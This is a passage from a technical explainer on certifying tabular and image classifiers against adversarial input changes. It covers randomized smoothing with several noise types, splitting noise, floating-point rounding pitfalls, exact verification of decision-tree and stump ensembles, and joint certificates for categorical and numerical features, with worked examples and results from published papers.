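| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.54 |
| 0.99993 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.63 |

The last row is the sampling cap for 100,000 votes. Uniform noise gives the largest radius for vote shares up to about 0.93. Gaussian noise is slightly better from there to about 0.95, and Laplace noise is best above that.

The order reverses because the radius depends on the centre of the noise distribution when the vote is close and on its tails when the vote is lopsided. Just above p = 0.5, each extra point of vote share increases the radius by an amount inversely proportional to the noise density at zero. That density is 0.50 for uniform noise, 0.69 for Gaussian and 1.22 for Laplace, so uniform noise gives the largest radius for a close vote. Near p = 1, the radius depends on how far out the rarest noise values lie. Uniform noise has no values beyond λ, while Laplace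 noise has the heaviest tails of the three and so gives the largest radius.

The table compares the noises at equal vote shares, but the same model can have a different vote share under each noise. If the model with a single cutoff has that cutoff 0.8 away, its vote share is 0.900 with uniform noise, 0.917 with Gaussian and 0.930 with Laplace, and all three certify a radius of exactly 0.8. For that model, the choice of noise only matters when the cutoff is more than λ away, because uniform noise can't certify a radius above λ. For models that use many features together, no formula gives the vote shares, so the noises have to be compared experimentally.

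Yang and colleagues ran that experiment on images, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. They trained networks at a range of noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius. On ImageNet, uniform noise reached 49% at an l1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise. Choosing a separate noise level for each radius largely removes the disadvantage of the cap, because a wider uniform distribution can reach any radius. An operator who must run one model at one noise level can't do this, so Laplace noise could certify larger radii on a table where most rows have vote shares near 1.

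### The best shape for an l1 budget

Yang and colleagues also explain why uniform noise does well when the vote is close. If the noise is spread evenly over a region, a small shift of the row shifts the region too, leaving a thin slice that no longer overlaps the original. The thinner the slice, the larger the certified radius. They prove that, among regions of equal volume, the cube has the smallest worst-case slice for l1 shifts.

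The difference can be worked out for simple shapes. For a small shift along one feature, the volume of the slice is the shift times the area of the shape's shadow in that direction. With every shape scaled to a volume of 1, the shadows are:

| Shape of the region | Two features | Six features |
|---|---|---|
| Cube (uniform noise) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ball | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Diamond, or l1 ball | 1.41 | 2.00 |

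These shapes also describe noise that is not spread evenly. Points of equal density form a sphere for Gaussian noise and a diamond for independent Laplace noise. For a diamond-shaped budget, the diamond has the largest slices, even though it matches the budget's shape. The shape with the smallest slices is a Wulff crystal, named after a physicist who studied the equilibrium shapes of crystals in 1901. For an l2 budget, it is a ball.

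The theorem for general noise compares only symmetric densities whose regions of high density have the same volumes, which controls their variance only indirectly. It also covers only vote shares just above one half. It therefore doesn't show that uniform noise is best in general, and it doesn't conflict with Laplace noise having the largest radius at a vote share of p = 0.99.

Not all cube-shaped noise certifies as large a radius as uniform noise. For example, Yang and colleagues consider noise whose density falls exponentially with the largest component, as e^(−‖t‖∞/λ), and whose certified l1 radius is at least 2dλ(p − 1/2). With six features and the same variance as above, this formula gives a radius of 0.64 at p = 0.9, compared with 0.80 for uniform noise. In their image experiments, several cube-shaped distributions matched uniform noise but none beat it.

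They also prove a limit that applies to any noise, even noise that changes from row to row. To be useful, the noise must leave rows at a distance of 1 distinguishable to at least some classifier. With such noise, a certificate that uses only the vote share cannot reach an l1 radius that grows with the number of features, d. For l∞, the radius has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. One way around the limit is to also estimate how steeply the vote share changes near the input. *Higher-Order Certification* does this and certifies more inputs against l1 shifts as a result.

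*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still uses the formulas from Yang and colleagues for its l∞ certificates. The "Laplace" in its title refers to an approximation method, not to Laplace noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between regions of the input space but keeps it constant within each region, and it certifies l2 radii with Gaussian noise. The same approach could work with uniform noise in a table, using a smaller λ for rows near a decision boundary, provided that all rows within the certified radius receive the same λ.

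### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, replaced added noise with random cuts. Each feature first has to be scaled to run from 0 to 1. For λ of at least 0.5, the method then treats each feature as follows:

1. Draw a cut point s evenly from 0 to 2λ.
2. If s is below 1, it cuts the range into two pieces. Report the midpoint of the piece that contains the feature's value.
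3. If s is 1 or more, there is no cut. Report 0.5, the midpoint of the whole range.

On this scale, the clerk's 40 hours are about 0.40, and 52 hours would be 0.52. A cut at 0.30 leaves both values in the upper piece, so the model receives 0.65 for both. A cut at 0.45 separates them, so the model receives 0.225 for 40 hours and 0.725 for 52. With λ = 1, the cut falls between them 6% of the time. For smaller values of λ, the method adds more cuts, spaced 2λ apart, so the model receives more detail.

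A cut separates the old value of a feature from the new one with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that this happens in at least one feature is at most the sum of these probabilities, r/(2λ). If it happens in no feature, the base classifier receives identical inputs and gives the same vote. The certified radius for two classes is therefore 2λ(p − 1/2), the same as for uniform noise.

The union bound allows the separate chances to be added whether or not the cuts are independent, so one random number can set all the cuts. Levine and Feizi choose a fixed offset for each feature when they train the model. At prediction time they draw a single number, add it to every offset and subtract 2λ from any result above 2λ. Each cut is still evenly distributed, which is all the proof requires. If the cuts were all in the same place, a large λ would often remove all information about the input. With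 λ = 2, for instance, every feature would be 0.5 in three quarters of the copies.

This shortcut doesn't work with added noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two features, λ = 0.5 and the same random amount added to both. The model checks whether the first feature exceeds the second by more than 0.4. For the row (0.8, 0.2), the difference is always 0.6, so the vote is unanimous and the usual formula would give a radius of 0.5. But moving to (0.6, 0.4), a total shift of 0.4, reduces the difference to 0.2 and reverses every vote.

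### Exact votes for quantized values

When a single random number sets the cuts for all features, the model can be run on every case. Suppose each feature has values in steps of 1/q, as image brightness does with q = 255. Cuts are then needed only halfway between steps, so the random number has only 2λq possible values. Running the model once for each gives the exact vote share and a derandomized certificate. Independent cuts for d features would require (2λq)^d runs.

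In a table, the numerical feature that needs the finest grid determines the number of runs. If weekly hours were ADULT's only numerical feature, scaled to 100 steps, λ = 1 would require 200 runs. But capital gain goes up to 99,999 dollars, and a common grid fine enough for single dollars has 100,000 steps and requires 200,000 runs, twice the usual number of random samples. Rounding the gain to the nearest 1,000 dollars brings the count back to 200, but a one-dollar change can then move the rounded value by a full step of 0.01, so the operator has to subtract 0.01 from the certified radius.

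### Reporting a blank instead of a misleading number

Splitting noise also gives the model cleaner inputs when λ is large. With added uniform noise and λ = 2, the noisy value of a feature scaled to between 0 and 1 falls between −1 and 2 three quarters of the time. Every value in that interval is equally likely whatever the true value was, so the model has to learn to ignore the whole interval. Splitting noise gives 0.5 in all of these cases, so the model has to learn to ignore only one value.

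Levine and Feizi compare the value that splitting noise gives a hidden feature to the code for a hidden feature in ablation. With λ = 2, splitting noise hides a feature in 75% of copies, and certifying a change across the feature's whole range requires a vote share above 0.75. Ablation that hides each feature with probability 0.75 has the same threshold for one changed feature. In the other 25% of copies, ablation shows the exact value, while splitting noise shows only which side of a cut the value is on. But splitting noise has lower thresholds for small shifts, such as 0.525 for a change of a tenth of the range.

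The method's published tests are on images. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so an l1 radius of 4 lets four of them move across the full range. The Laplace and uniform results come from Yang and colleagues, whose test conditions Levine and Feizi matched as closely as possible.

| l1 radius | Laplace | Uniform | Splitting, exact vote |
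|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 | 39% | 59% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% | 51% |
| 4 | 3% | 18% | 34% |

To find the source of the improvement, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent random cuts and the usual sampling. At medium noise levels it did about as well as uniform noise, so the gain there came mainly from computing the vote exactly. At high noise levels it did much better than uniform noise, which suggests that the cleaner inputs helped. Adding a layer trained to remove the uniform noise didn't close the gap.

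Part of the gain from exact voting comes from certifying winners with less than half the votes, and such winners cannot occur in a tabular dataset with only two classes. The time saved depends on the grid. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, the exact method needed about 3,100 runs instead of 100,000 and took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Threat Models* (2022) extends the same deterministic method to distances that sum |δᵢ|ᵖ over the features, with 0 < p < 1. These distances lie between the l1 distance and the l0 count. They are smaller when a given total shift is in one feature than when it is spread over several.

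### Features with limits

The usual l1 formulas allow one feature to take the entire shift, even if that puts it outside its possible range. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, point out that a defender can easily detect such inputs, and derive certificates that cover only inputs within the allowed range. They report significantly better l1 robustness on images with the same classifiers and noise.

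The overlap between the cubes shows one way that limits on feature values can help. Suppose a row has six features that run from 0 to 1, the noise has λ = 3 and the adversary's l1 budget is 2. If the whole shift goes into one feature, as the ordinary formula assumes, Δ is 2/6 and the vote share must exceed 0.833. But no feature can move by more than 1, so the adversary must spread the full shift over at least two. The cubes then share (5/6)² of their volume, and the threshold falls to 0.806. If every feature starts in the middle of its range, none can move by more than 0.5, so the adversary must change at least four and the threshold falls to 0.794.

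The gain disappears when the budget is small enough to fit within one feature. This calculation also requires independent noise, so it doesn't apply to linked cuts. The limits should come from what the field means, not from the training data. ADULT's highest recorded value for weekly hours is 99, but someone could claim 110, and the operator would have no reason to reject the row. A limit of 168, the number of hours in a week, is safe if the system rejects anything above it.

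### Rounding errors that void a certificate

All these radii assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result when they add noise to a number. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can make a certificate false. Its example classifier takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly x. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1.

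They smooth this classifier with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. It returns 1 for essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of the input 210/255, and a cautious estimate of the vote share gives a certified radius of 1.26. It returns 1 for only 46% of the noisy copies of the input 0, which is 0.82 away, so the prediction changes well inside the certified radius. When the computer adds noise to 210/255, rounding leaves a trace of that starting value in the last digits of the result. The classifier detects this trace, so it can tell apart noisy copies that should be indistinguishable.

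The traces accumulate as the number of features grows. Voráček and Hein estimate that a noisy copy of a typical CIFAR-10 image has about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of a certain other image whose values differ from the original's by at most 2/255. They built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at an l2 radius of 3, even though each test image has another image within a distance of 1 that receives a different prediction. A supplier who knew the test set could use such a model to obtain false certificates.

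For ordinary networks, the practical difference appears small. The standard procedure and a corrected one gave almost the same certified accuracy in every comparison Voráček and Hein ran. Jin and others reported successful rounding attacks on smoothed models, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. They suggest that some of the apparent successes may have been sampling error, since the attack tried many candidates and judged each by a simple majority.

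The correction rounds each noisy value to a fixed grid before it reaches the model. The program computes the probability of each grid point in advance with high-precision arithmetic, then picks a point using random whole numbers, because adding noise and then rounding could leave traces. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with the corrected procedure and 9.82 with the standard one when all images shared the same random draws. For the one-number classifier, the correction reduced the certified radius from 1.26 to 0.6, which no longer reaches the input 0.

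This procedure is fast because image values are already on a grid. For features that can take any value, Voráček and Hein suggest rounding the input, certifying the rounded version and subtracting the rounding distance from the radius. The loss is small for a table, at most 0.003 in l1 with six features and a grid of 1/1,000. The alternative is to compute the grid probabilities separately for each input value. They consider this slow for large images, but a table with six numerical columns needs only six such calculations per row.

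Their experiments used Gaussian noise, but adding Laplace or uniform noise causes the same kind of rounding. They also note that an earlier attack on differential privacy exploited rounding in standard Laplace samplers. Splitting noise avoids rounding from addition because the program compares the feature with the cut instead of adding noise to it.

Uniform noise is also easy to correct when a feature has whole-number values. The program can add a whole number of hours drawn uniformly from −24 to 24, and computers add whole numbers of this size exactly. Each row then has 49 equally likely noisy values. A 12-hour shift moves 12 of them out of the overlap, so certifying the prediction against that shift requires a vote share above 0.5 + 12/49, or about 0.745.

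## How are decision trees and stumps certified without sampling?

Most of the noise certificates so far treat the model as a black box and estimate its vote by sampling. Decision trees are among the most accurate models for tables, and their structure is simple enough for a program to compute the effect of every allowed change. A tree classifies a row through a chain of splits. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, such as 45 weekly hours, and sends the row left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. A stump is a tree with a single split. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees or stumps, and the total determines the class. Boosting, a common way to build an ensemble, adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

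### One tree

Each leaf covers a box, meaning a range of values for every feature. The smallest perturbation that reaches a leaf moves each feature that lies outside its range to the nearest edge and keeps the others fixed. Suppose a high-income leaf requires at least 46 weekly hours and a capital gain of at least 5,870 dollars. The clerk has 40 hours and a gain of 2,174 dollars, so he is half a standard deviation short on each. The leaf is therefore at an l1 distance of 1.0 and an l0 distance of 2.

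*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this calculation works for l0, l1, l2 and l∞. Repeating it for every leaf that predicts a different class and taking the smallest result gives the true robust radius, in time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features.

### Many trees as an integer program

In an ensemble, the attacker has to find a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single row can reach. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write this search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

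1. Each split condition, such as "hours below 45", has a variable that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Constraints keep the conditions consistent, since hours below 45 are also below 50.
2. Each leaf has a variable too. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and every condition on the path to it must hold.
3. The scores of the active leaves must add up to the opposite class.
4. The solver minimizes the distance from the original row. The thresholds cut each feature into intervals, and moving into an interval has a fixed price. For l1 the price is the distance to the interval's nearest edge. For l0 it is one unit, or a different weight for each feature.

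The solution is the nearest row with a different prediction, so the certificate is both sound and complete. The l0 weights can also handle one-hot categories. If every column has a variable, the analyst can require exactly one column per field to be 1 and give each flipped column a weight of one half, so that a changed category adds one to the distance.

The difficulty is running time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any row gets a positive score is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as an ensemble. Each clause becomes a small tree that returns 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false, so the total is positive only when every clause is true.

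Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, evaluated this program on tables including ADULT and CREDIT. They verified random forests, which are ensembles of independently trained trees, with 5 to 125 trees of depth 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a large power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made verification 10 to over 1,000 times faster. They tested only l∞ changes and coded categories as whole numbers. With this coding, a small shift can change a category only to its neighbours in an arbitrary list, so their results provide little evidence about l0 budgets.

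### When features share a budget

An l∞ budget lets the adversary change every feature by up to the full budget. This makes the worst case easy to find for stumps, because the adversary can choose the most damaging value of each feature separately. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to compute the exact worst score of a stump ensemble.

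With l0 and l1 budgets, changing one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. This is easy to handle for stumps under an l0 budget, because each changed feature uses one unit. The program computes how far each feature could lower the score, sorts the features by that amount and takes the r0 largest. Wang and colleagues show that the result is exact.

Under an l1 budget, the changes have different prices. Suppose a class leads by 0.7 and the adversary can spend 1.0:

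| Feature | Shift needed to cross the threshold | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Changing feature A gives the largest drop in score, both in total and per unit of perturbation, but it leaves too little of the l1 budget for another change, and the original class keeps a lead of 0.1. Changing B and C instead lowers the score by 0.8 and changes the prediction. Choosing which features to change is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues prove that any knapsack problem can be rewritten as l1 verification of stumps, which makes verification NP-complete.

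| Model | l∞ | l0 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Stump ensemble | polynomial time | sorting | NP-complete |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Faster bounds

Wang and colleagues use an incomplete method for stumps under an l1 budget. Their program divides the budget into small steps and processes the features one at a time. For each amount of the budget used so far, it stores the lowest score the adversary could have reached. It rounds in the adversary's favour to keep the bound sound.

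One experiment compared the fast bound with the integer program on ensembles of 20 stumps trained to resist l∞ changes. The two methods gave the same verified error, which is the share of test rows that are misclassified or lack a certificate, on both medical tables. It was 10.94% on BREASTCANCER at a radius of 0.3 and 35.06% on DIABETES at 0.05. On BREASTCANCER, the fast bound took 0.25 milliseconds per row and the integer program took 30.

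The exact l0 check gave much worse results for the same models. With one changed feature, verified error was 95.62% on BREASTCANCER and 100% on DIABETES, compared with 4.50% for distinguishing handwritten 1s from 5s. Because the check is complete, these errors are real failures rather than rows the method was too weak to certify. A small table has few features, so a single feature can account for much of the total score.

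In ensembles of deeper trees, two leaves can each be within an l1 budget even though no single perturbation within that budget reaches both. Suppose the row is at (0, 0), a leaf of one tree requires the first feature to be at least 0.6, and a leaf of another tree requires the same of the second. Each leaf is within a budget of 1, and the two boxes overlap, but reaching both requires a total change of 1.2. Under an l∞ budget, checking pairs of boxes is enough to rule out impossible combinations. For l1, Wang and colleagues also compute the distance to the region where the boxes overlap. They do this for small groups of trees and add up the groups' worst scores. On ensembles of 20 trees, the bound was within 0.2 points of the exact verified error and 2 to 8 times faster to compute.

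Fast verification also made training for l1 robustness practical. Wang and colleagues add one stump at a time and choose its feature, threshold and scores to minimize the loss under the worst change the bound allows. On BREASTCANCER at an l1 radius of 1.0, verified error was 95.6% with ordinary training, 99.3% with l∞ training and 35.8% with l1 training.

### The exact vote of a stump ensemble

Horváth and colleagues smooth the ensemble instead of verifying it directly. They certify it with the usual formulas for a vote over noisy copies of the input, but compute the vote share without sampling any copies.

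Each stump returns a score between 0 and 1, and the ensemble predicts class 1 if the average exceeds 0.5. Horváth and colleagues compute the vote in four steps:

1. Group the stumps that split on the same feature. The sum of their scores is a step function of that feature, which they call a meta-stump.
2. For each interval between thresholds, compute the probability that the noisy feature falls there. This gives the distribution of the group's score.
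3. Combine the groups one at a time. If the noise is independent across features, the groups' scores are independent too, so the probabilities multiply.
4. Add up the probability of all totals on the winning side. This is the exact vote share.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. To avoid enumerating them all, Horváth and colleagues round every leaf score to a grid, usually of 100 steps. Many combinations then have the same total, so dynamic programming, which saves partial results instead of recomputing them, stores only one probability for each total. The certificate is still exact because the rounded ensemble is also the one used for prediction.

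### Two features, worked by hand

Suppose a model predicts income from weekly hours and years of education, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The row has 0 for hours and 0.4 for education. The noise is uniform with λ = 1, and there are three stumps:

| Split | Score if above | Score otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| hours > −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| hours > 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| education > 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

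The prediction is a high income if the three scores total more than 1.5. Noisy hours range from −1 to 1, so the two stumps for hours together return

- 0.5 with probability 0.3 (hours up to −0.4),
- 0.9 with probability 0.5 (between the thresholds),
- 1.4 with probability 0.2 (hours above 0.6).

Noisy education ranges from −0.6 to 1.4. Its stump returns 0.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. Combining the two features gives:

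| Total score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 1.4 | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 2.3 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.04 |

Low income has a vote share of 0.24 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.70. The certified l1 radius is 2 × (0.70 − 0.5) = 0.4, or about five working hours.

The radius is exact for this row, because raising hours by 0.4 increases the probability of passing the upper threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, which ties the vote. But the original three stumps, without noise, are more robust than their smoothed version, since changing their prediction takes a shift of 0.6 in either feature. Smoothing produces a different classifier, which may be more or less robust than the original, so the results depend heavily on training.

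### Training under noise

Stumps trained on clean data can fail on noisy data. In one test, Horváth and colleagues trained stumps to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and smoothed them with uniform noise of λ = 4. The stumps trained on clean images returned the same class for every image, so their accuracy was 51.9% at every radius tested.

Horváth and colleagues' own training method counts each row on both sides of a split, weighted by the probability that its noisy value falls on that side. If a feature has the value 0.3, the noise has λ = 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the noisy value falls below the threshold 60% of the time, so the row counts as 0.6 of a row on the left and 0.4 on the right. The method searches for the threshold that leaves the least uncertainty about the label, measured by entropy. Each leaf's score is then the weighted share of class 1 rows on its side. Horváth and colleagues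 prove that, for the best threshold, these scores maximize the likelihood of the training labels under the noise. They train one stump per feature and discard those that give little information about the label.

On the handwritten digits, this method had a certified accuracy of 76.0% at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 72.5% for training on randomly drawn noisy copies.

### Two ways to boost

Stumps trained separately cannot correct one another's errors. Ordinary gradient boosting adds stumps that reduce the error in the ensemble's current prediction, but a certificate requires more than a correct prediction. With λ = 2 and a target radius of 1, for instance, the right class needs more than 75% of the votes. For a low-income row, this means the 75th percentile of the noisy scores must be no higher than 0.5. RobTreeBoost, the first of the two boosting schemes, therefore computes the error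 at a chosen percentile and trains the next stump to reduce it. Horváth and colleagues used this scheme for the two medical tables, adding 30 stumps on BREASTCANCER and 15 on DIABETES.

RobAdaBoost builds 20 stump ensembles in turn. After each one, it gives more weight to the training rows that ensemble failed to certify at the target radius. The 20 ensembles then vote, and those with fewer such failures get more weight. The certified radius is the largest one at which ensembles with more than half the total weight are certified for the same class. Suppose three ensembles have weights of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 and radii of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The first two hold 60% of the weight, so the combined radius is 0.7.

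### Results for l1 shifts

Horváth and colleagues compared their models with the l1-trained stumps of Wang and colleagues. Each cell below gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. All features range from 0 to 1. The first two datasets are tabular, and the others are images of pairs of handwritten digits and photographs of shoes.

| Dataset | l1 radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed, no boosting | Smoothed, boosted |
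|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREASTCANCER | 1.0 | 64.2% (98.5%) | 81.0% (100.0%) | 83.9% (100.0%) |
| DIABETES | 0.05 | 68.2% (72.7%) | 69.5% (76.0%) | 72.1% (77.9%) |
| Shoes | 0.5 | 67.8% (87.6%) | 83.3% (85.8%) | 84.2% (87.2%) |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 1.0 | 83.8% (95.5%) | 94.1% (96.6%) | 98.1% (99.3%) |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1.0 | 66.5% (92.3%) | 93.9% (96.3%) | 94.1% (96.6%) |

The improvement over 64.2% comes from the smoothed models being more robust. Horváth and colleagues describe the earlier verification method as overestimating what the adversary can do, but a better proof could not have raised the 64.2%, because Wang and colleagues computed the earlier models' errors with the exact integer program.

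The reported percentages for BREASTCANCER and DIABETES are consistent with small test sets, of 137 and 154 rows respectively. If so, the boosted models improve on Wang and colleagues' models by 27 rows on BREASTCANCER but only six on DIABETES.

The BREASTCANCER figures also need a baseline, such as a constant model that predicts the same class for every row. In the l2 experiment described earlier, the stumps trained on clean rows always predicted one class, which made up about a quarter of the test rows. Always predicting the other class would therefore give a certified accuracy of about 74% at any radius, which is higher than the earlier method's 64.2% and about 10 points below the boosted result. Over five different splits, stumps with λ = 2 averaged 72.8% at a radius of 1.0, while a constant model averaged 65.0%.

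When features are scaled from 0 to 1, an l1 radius of 1 covers moving any one feature across its whole observed range, so the BREASTCANCER certificates at that radius also hold when one feature changes to any value within its range. The l∞-trained stumps failed this kind of test on almost every row.

Stump ensembles can also handle purely categorical tables, with a separate score for each category. The exact l0 check then needs no noise. On MUSHROOM, whose 22 categorical features describe edible and poisonous mushrooms, Horváth and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.6% and certified accuracies of 87.1%, 81.2% and 70.5% for one, two and three changed features. They also combine this check with the smoothed vote on numerical features to certify against simultaneous changes to categorical and numerical features.

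### What exact computation adds to sampling

To isolate the effect of exact computation, Horváth and colleagues certified the same stump ensembles with exact and sampled votes. They used handwritten 1s and 5s, with λ = 4 for uniform noise and σ = 0.5 for Gaussian noise.

| Method | Average l1 radius, uniform noise | Average l2 radius, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples | 2.809 | 0.680 |
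| 1,000 samples | 3.337 | 1.102 |
| 100,000 samples | 3.456 | 1.627 |
| exact vote | 3.467 | 2.161 |

For l2, computing the vote exactly increased the average certified radius by 33% compared with estimating it from 100,000 samples, because it removed the cap that sampling puts on the radius. For l1, the increase was only 0.3%, because the cap barely affects the radius under uniform noise.

The main advantages for l1 certificates are therefore speed and certainty. Certifying the whole test set took less than a tenth of a second for each medical table. The certificate has no sampling error, and because the program never adds noise to a number, it also avoids the rounding traces that Voráček and Hein found in sampled noise. Summing the probabilities can still introduce small rounding errors.

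The method needs noise that is independent across features and has a known distribution for each feature. Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise all work, but the linked cuts of Levine and Feizi do not.

### A tree that uses each feature once

Lee and colleagues found that a tree's vote is also easy to compute when all features are binary, the noise keeps each value with probability a, and the tree uses each feature in at most one split.

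The calculation starts at the leaves. At each split, the noisy row takes the branch that matches its true value with probability a and the other branch with probability 1 − a, so the split's vote share is a weighted average of the shares below it. Suppose a = 0.8 and a tree first checks flag A. If A is 1, the leaf gives the class a probability of 0.9. If A is 0, the tree checks flag B and returns 0.7 for B = 1 and 0.3 for B = 0. For a row with both flags set to 1:

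- the split on B has a share of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,
- the whole tree has a share of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.844.

Changing a flag swaps the two weights at its split and affects no other split. Once the budget is divided between the left and right branches, the attacks on them are therefore separate problems. A recursive program tries every division at each split, with and without a change to the split's own feature, and finds the exact worst case. In the example, changing A lowers the share to 0.676, changing B lowers it to 0.796 and changing both lowers it to 0.484, so the certified radius is 1. The general bound for substitution noise would require a share above 0.875 to certify one change, so it would give this row no certificate.

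Lee and colleagues tested the method on Bace, a set of 1,513 molecules labelled by a biophysical property. Each molecule has 1,024 yes-or-no features recording which chemical substructures it contains. They compared their smoothed tree with an ordinary tree, both limited to a depth of 10. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive molecule above a random negative one. The adversary could alter a set fraction of the test molecules, by up to r0 features each, and chose the ones that lowered the AUC most.

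Changing one feature was always enough to push the ordinary tree's probability to 0 or 1, so larger budgets made no difference. The smoothed tree was more robust at every budget tested. Lee and colleagues computed the smoothed tree's worst case exactly but attacked the ordinary tree with a greedy search, which may miss the worst change, so the smoothed tree's true advantage is at least as large as measured. The exact worst-case probability differed from the general bound by an average of 0.358 for one change and 0.402 for two, which are large gaps on a scale from 0 to 1.

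Using each feature only once severely restricts trees on tables with fewer features. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 splits, just within the 1,024 features of Bace, but ADULT's 102 one-hot columns allow a full tree of depth 6 at most. Changing one category would also flip two of those columns, so the certificate would need an l0 budget of 2 to cover the change.

### Deep boosted trees

Horváth and colleagues extend their method to trees of any depth, provided that no two trees use the same feature. Each tree then replaces a meta-stump, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities for the features on its path. But boosted trees normally reuse features. If two trees split on weekly hours, the same noise affects both scores, so their probabilities can no longer be multiplied. Under the extension, an ensemble could contain at most six trees that split on ADULT's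 six numerical features.

An operator with an ensemble of hundreds of deep trees can still sample the vote, try the integer program or use the incomplete bound of Wang and colleagues, but none of these gives a fast and exact l0 or l1 certificate at that size.

Horváth and colleagues consider this limitation unimportant in practice because deeper trees have proved more fragile than stumps. In Wang and colleagues' tests on BREASTCANCER at an l1 radius of 1.0, five trees of depth 5 had a certified accuracy of 53.0%, compared with 64.2% for 20 stumps. But the trees were trained with a looser bound, which adds up the worst case of each earlier tree even if no single row can cause all of them. The lower accuracy may therefore be due as much to the training method as to the depth.

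Stump ensembles also cannot represent interactions between features, such as a mismatch between a card's country and the buyer's, because they add up one function per feature. Trees with two levels of splits can represent such interactions, but these tests don't measure this difference.

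## How can one certificate cover changed categories and shifted numbers together?

An applicant who misstates an occupation can also adjust the hours worked. An l0 certificate for the categories and an l1 certificate for the numbers each hold only if the other type of feature stays the same. A joint certificate covers an adversary who changes up to r0 categories and shifts the numbers by up to r1 in total.

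### Two valid certificates, one changed prediction

Certifying the categories and numbers separately and reporting both radii does not guarantee robustness when both change together. A small example shows why. Suppose a row has one categorical field, with values A to E, and one number. Substitution noise keeps the category with probability 0.4 and switches it to each other value with probability 0.15. Uniform noise with λ = 1 is added to the number. The model predicts a low income if the noisy number is below −0.5 or the noisy category is A, B or C.

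| Row | Number below −0.5 | Category A, B or C | Vote share for low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 (original) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| D, 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.588 |
| A, 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| D, 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 |

The original vote share of 0.775 clears the threshold of 0.75 for one changed category and gives an l1 radius of 0.55 for the number. Both certificates are correct, as the second and third rows show. But an adversary who changes A to D and adds 0.5 to the number stays within both budgets and changes the prediction. Each certificate is valid only if the winner's whole lead is available to absorb one kind of change, and here each change can use up part of that lead.

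Delattre and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper on hybrid smoothing that this is a general problem. The worst-case classifier ranks noisy copies by likelihood ratio. With independent noise, the joint ratio is the category's ratio times the number's ratio, so a very typical category can make up for an untypical number. Separate certificates would need a worst-case classifier that applies one cutoff to the category and another to the number, and in general no pair of cutoffs gives the right ranking. The paper's counterexample has a category with two noisy outcomes and a number with Gaussian noise. It sets the outcomes' ratios to 1 and a large M, which is impossible because if one ratio is above 1, the other must be below 1. But the argument only needs the two ratios to differ.

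### Multiplying the overlaps

A valid combined certificate follows from standard facts about total variation distance. Let Δ0 be the total variation distance between the distributions of the two rows' noisy categories, and let Δ1 be the same distance for their noisy numbers. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus their distance.

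Write P0 and Q0 for the probabilities of a noisy category under the original and altered rows, and P1 and Q1 for those of a noisy number. If the two noises are independent, the probabilities multiply, and for every outcome

min(P0·P1, Q0·Q1) ≥ min(P0, Q0) × min(P1, Q1).

Adding this up over all outcomes shows that the joint overlap is at least (1 − Δ0)(1 − Δ1). The vote share therefore falls by at most

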